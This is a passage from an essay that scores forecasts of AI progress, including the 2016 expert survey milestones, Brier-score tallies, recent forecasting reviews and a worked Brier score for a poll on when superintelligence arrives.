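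The Go milestone was for an AI to win with only about as much practice as Lee Sedol had. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee when the survey went out, but Grace and colleagues note that it had probably played about 100 million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The forecast depended heavily on the form of the question. Respondents asked for a number of years gave a median of 8.5, so the milestone would have been due by early 2025. The average over both forms of the question puts it in 2034.

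Forecasts for whole occupations are harder to check. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to replace truck drivers within ten years, however the question was asked, and the combined forecast was 2027. Driverless trucks now run on some American highways, but they are far from handling every road and every kind of weather. For AI researchers, the median answer among people asked for probabilities was 0% within ten years and 1% within 20. The ten-year forecast has held up, but if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, machines will be able to replace AI researchers nine years before the 20-year period ends in 2036.

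### Scoring all 32 milestones

Ten rows can't represent the whole list, and the only full tally that is easy to find is Levermore's from February 2023. He judged that AI had reached ten of the 32 milestones, close to the forecast of about nine that he estimated from the medians of the respondents who were asked for years. He was unsure of some verdicts and thought the true number could be from seven to 15.

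The researchers did less well at predicting which tasks would come first. They had thought seven of the 32 tasks were likely, but not almost certain, to have happened by then. AI had managed three of those seven. The other four were laundry and three games: StarCraft, Angry Birds, and a set of Atari games with 20 minutes of practice. AI had also managed six tasks to which the researchers had given less than even odds, mostly involving language, speech or code. The games may be a special case, because the question was whether a top lab could do a task if it wanted to, and labs with nothing to gain from Angry Birds may never have tried it.

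Levermore also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of how far forecasts are from what happened. For each task, he took the probability the researchers gave, subtracted 1 if the task had happened or 0 if it had not, and squared the result. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner.

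The score of 0.21, which Levermore calls fairly good, is only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Someone who knew in advance that ten of the 32 would happen, but not which ten, could also have scored 0.21 by answering 31% for each. The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because Levermore rounded most of their probabilities down instead of estimating them between the stated dates. Still, the score mostly reflects a good guess at the overall pace, and that guess has since proved badly wrong for mathematics.

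### More recent forecasts

The researchers in 2016 had to forecast decades ahead. In the past two years, many forecasters have still underestimated AI progress, even though most forecasts covered only the next year or two.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what those leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months.

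Mathematics was again the largest miss. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. The median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven in September 2026. The respondents had seen ChatGPT and its successors, unlike the researchers of 2016, and their median was still almost 30 years too late. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the survey, which Grace had described as "coming soon".

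Todd is more bullish than most, and he chose which forecasts to score, including his own. However, his account of his own errors is specific. He had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it reached 94% by September. He thinks his mistake was setting his forecasts halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, because the faster one continued. He correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

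A survey run by AI Digest at the start of 2025 gives a less one-sided result. It drew 421 people, most of whom worked or studied in AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
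| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These enthusiasts predicted benchmark results well and were even too optimistic about one benchmark. Their revenue forecast was off by almost half, and Epoch AI calculates that the outdated starting figure the survey gave them explains only part of the gap. They overestimated how worried the public would become.

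People who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate in the short term, so short-term accuracy is limited evidence for either timeline. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will do every job, because they disagree about how much the tests prove.

The LEAP experts were much too cautious about programming. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so each extra problem raised the score by almost seven points. The forecast was still wrong by five years, but the improvement was smaller than it looks in percentages.

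Forecasters can also overcorrect. After Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, Cotra raised her guess for the time horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to over 100. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her first guess. But it comes from harder tasks, on which the same model would have a shorter horizon, so neither guess can be compared with it directly.

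Even the *AI 2027* scenario was too slow on one measure. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

### A score for the fellows

The Brier score can also be applied to Etzioni's poll, if one pretends that the shares of fellows were probabilities. That makes a forecast of 0% for the first box, 7.5% for the second, 67.5% for the third and 25% for "never". With four boxes, the score is

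*B* = (*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *o*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *o*₃)² + (*p*₄ − *o*₄)²

where *p* is the probability given to a box, and *o* is 1 for the box that turns out to be right and 0 for the others. Here 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, so the results are not comparable with Levermore's. If superintelligence arrives before March 2041, the score is

0² + (0.075 − 1)² + 0.675² + 0.25² = 1.37

The table gives the other outcomes and adds two forecasts for comparison. One puts 25% on each box, as someone with no information might. The other uses the example from the first section, in which the fellows ticked the same boxes but gave superintelligence, on average, a 35% chance of arriving by 2041. It keeps 25% for "never" and puts the remaining 40% after 2041.

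| Outcome | Shares treated as probabilities | 25% on each box | Same ticks, 35% by 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence before March 2041 | 1.37 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Superintelligence later | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Never | 1.02 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Taken at face value, the poll is a confident forecast that superintelligence will arrive late. It would score very well if superintelligence came after March 2041, and much worse than a blind guess if it came before. Someone who is sure that superintelligence will come eventually should expect the blind guess to score better only if they put the chance of arrival before that date above 48%.

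The last column shows how much it matters that shares of people are not probabilities. If superintelligence came in 2035, the fellows' real forecast might score 1.37 or 0.65, and nobody can tell which. The zero for the first box has the same problem, since a fellow who saw a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2026 would have left it blank too.

Even with real probabilities, a single question would be weak evidence of skill, because an event with a 7.5% chance happens about one time in 13. Nobody can assign any of these scores until superintelligence arrives. If March 2041 passes without it, 1.37 will no longer be a possible score, but nobody will know yet whether the fellows who ticked "more than 25 years" or those who ticked "never" were right.
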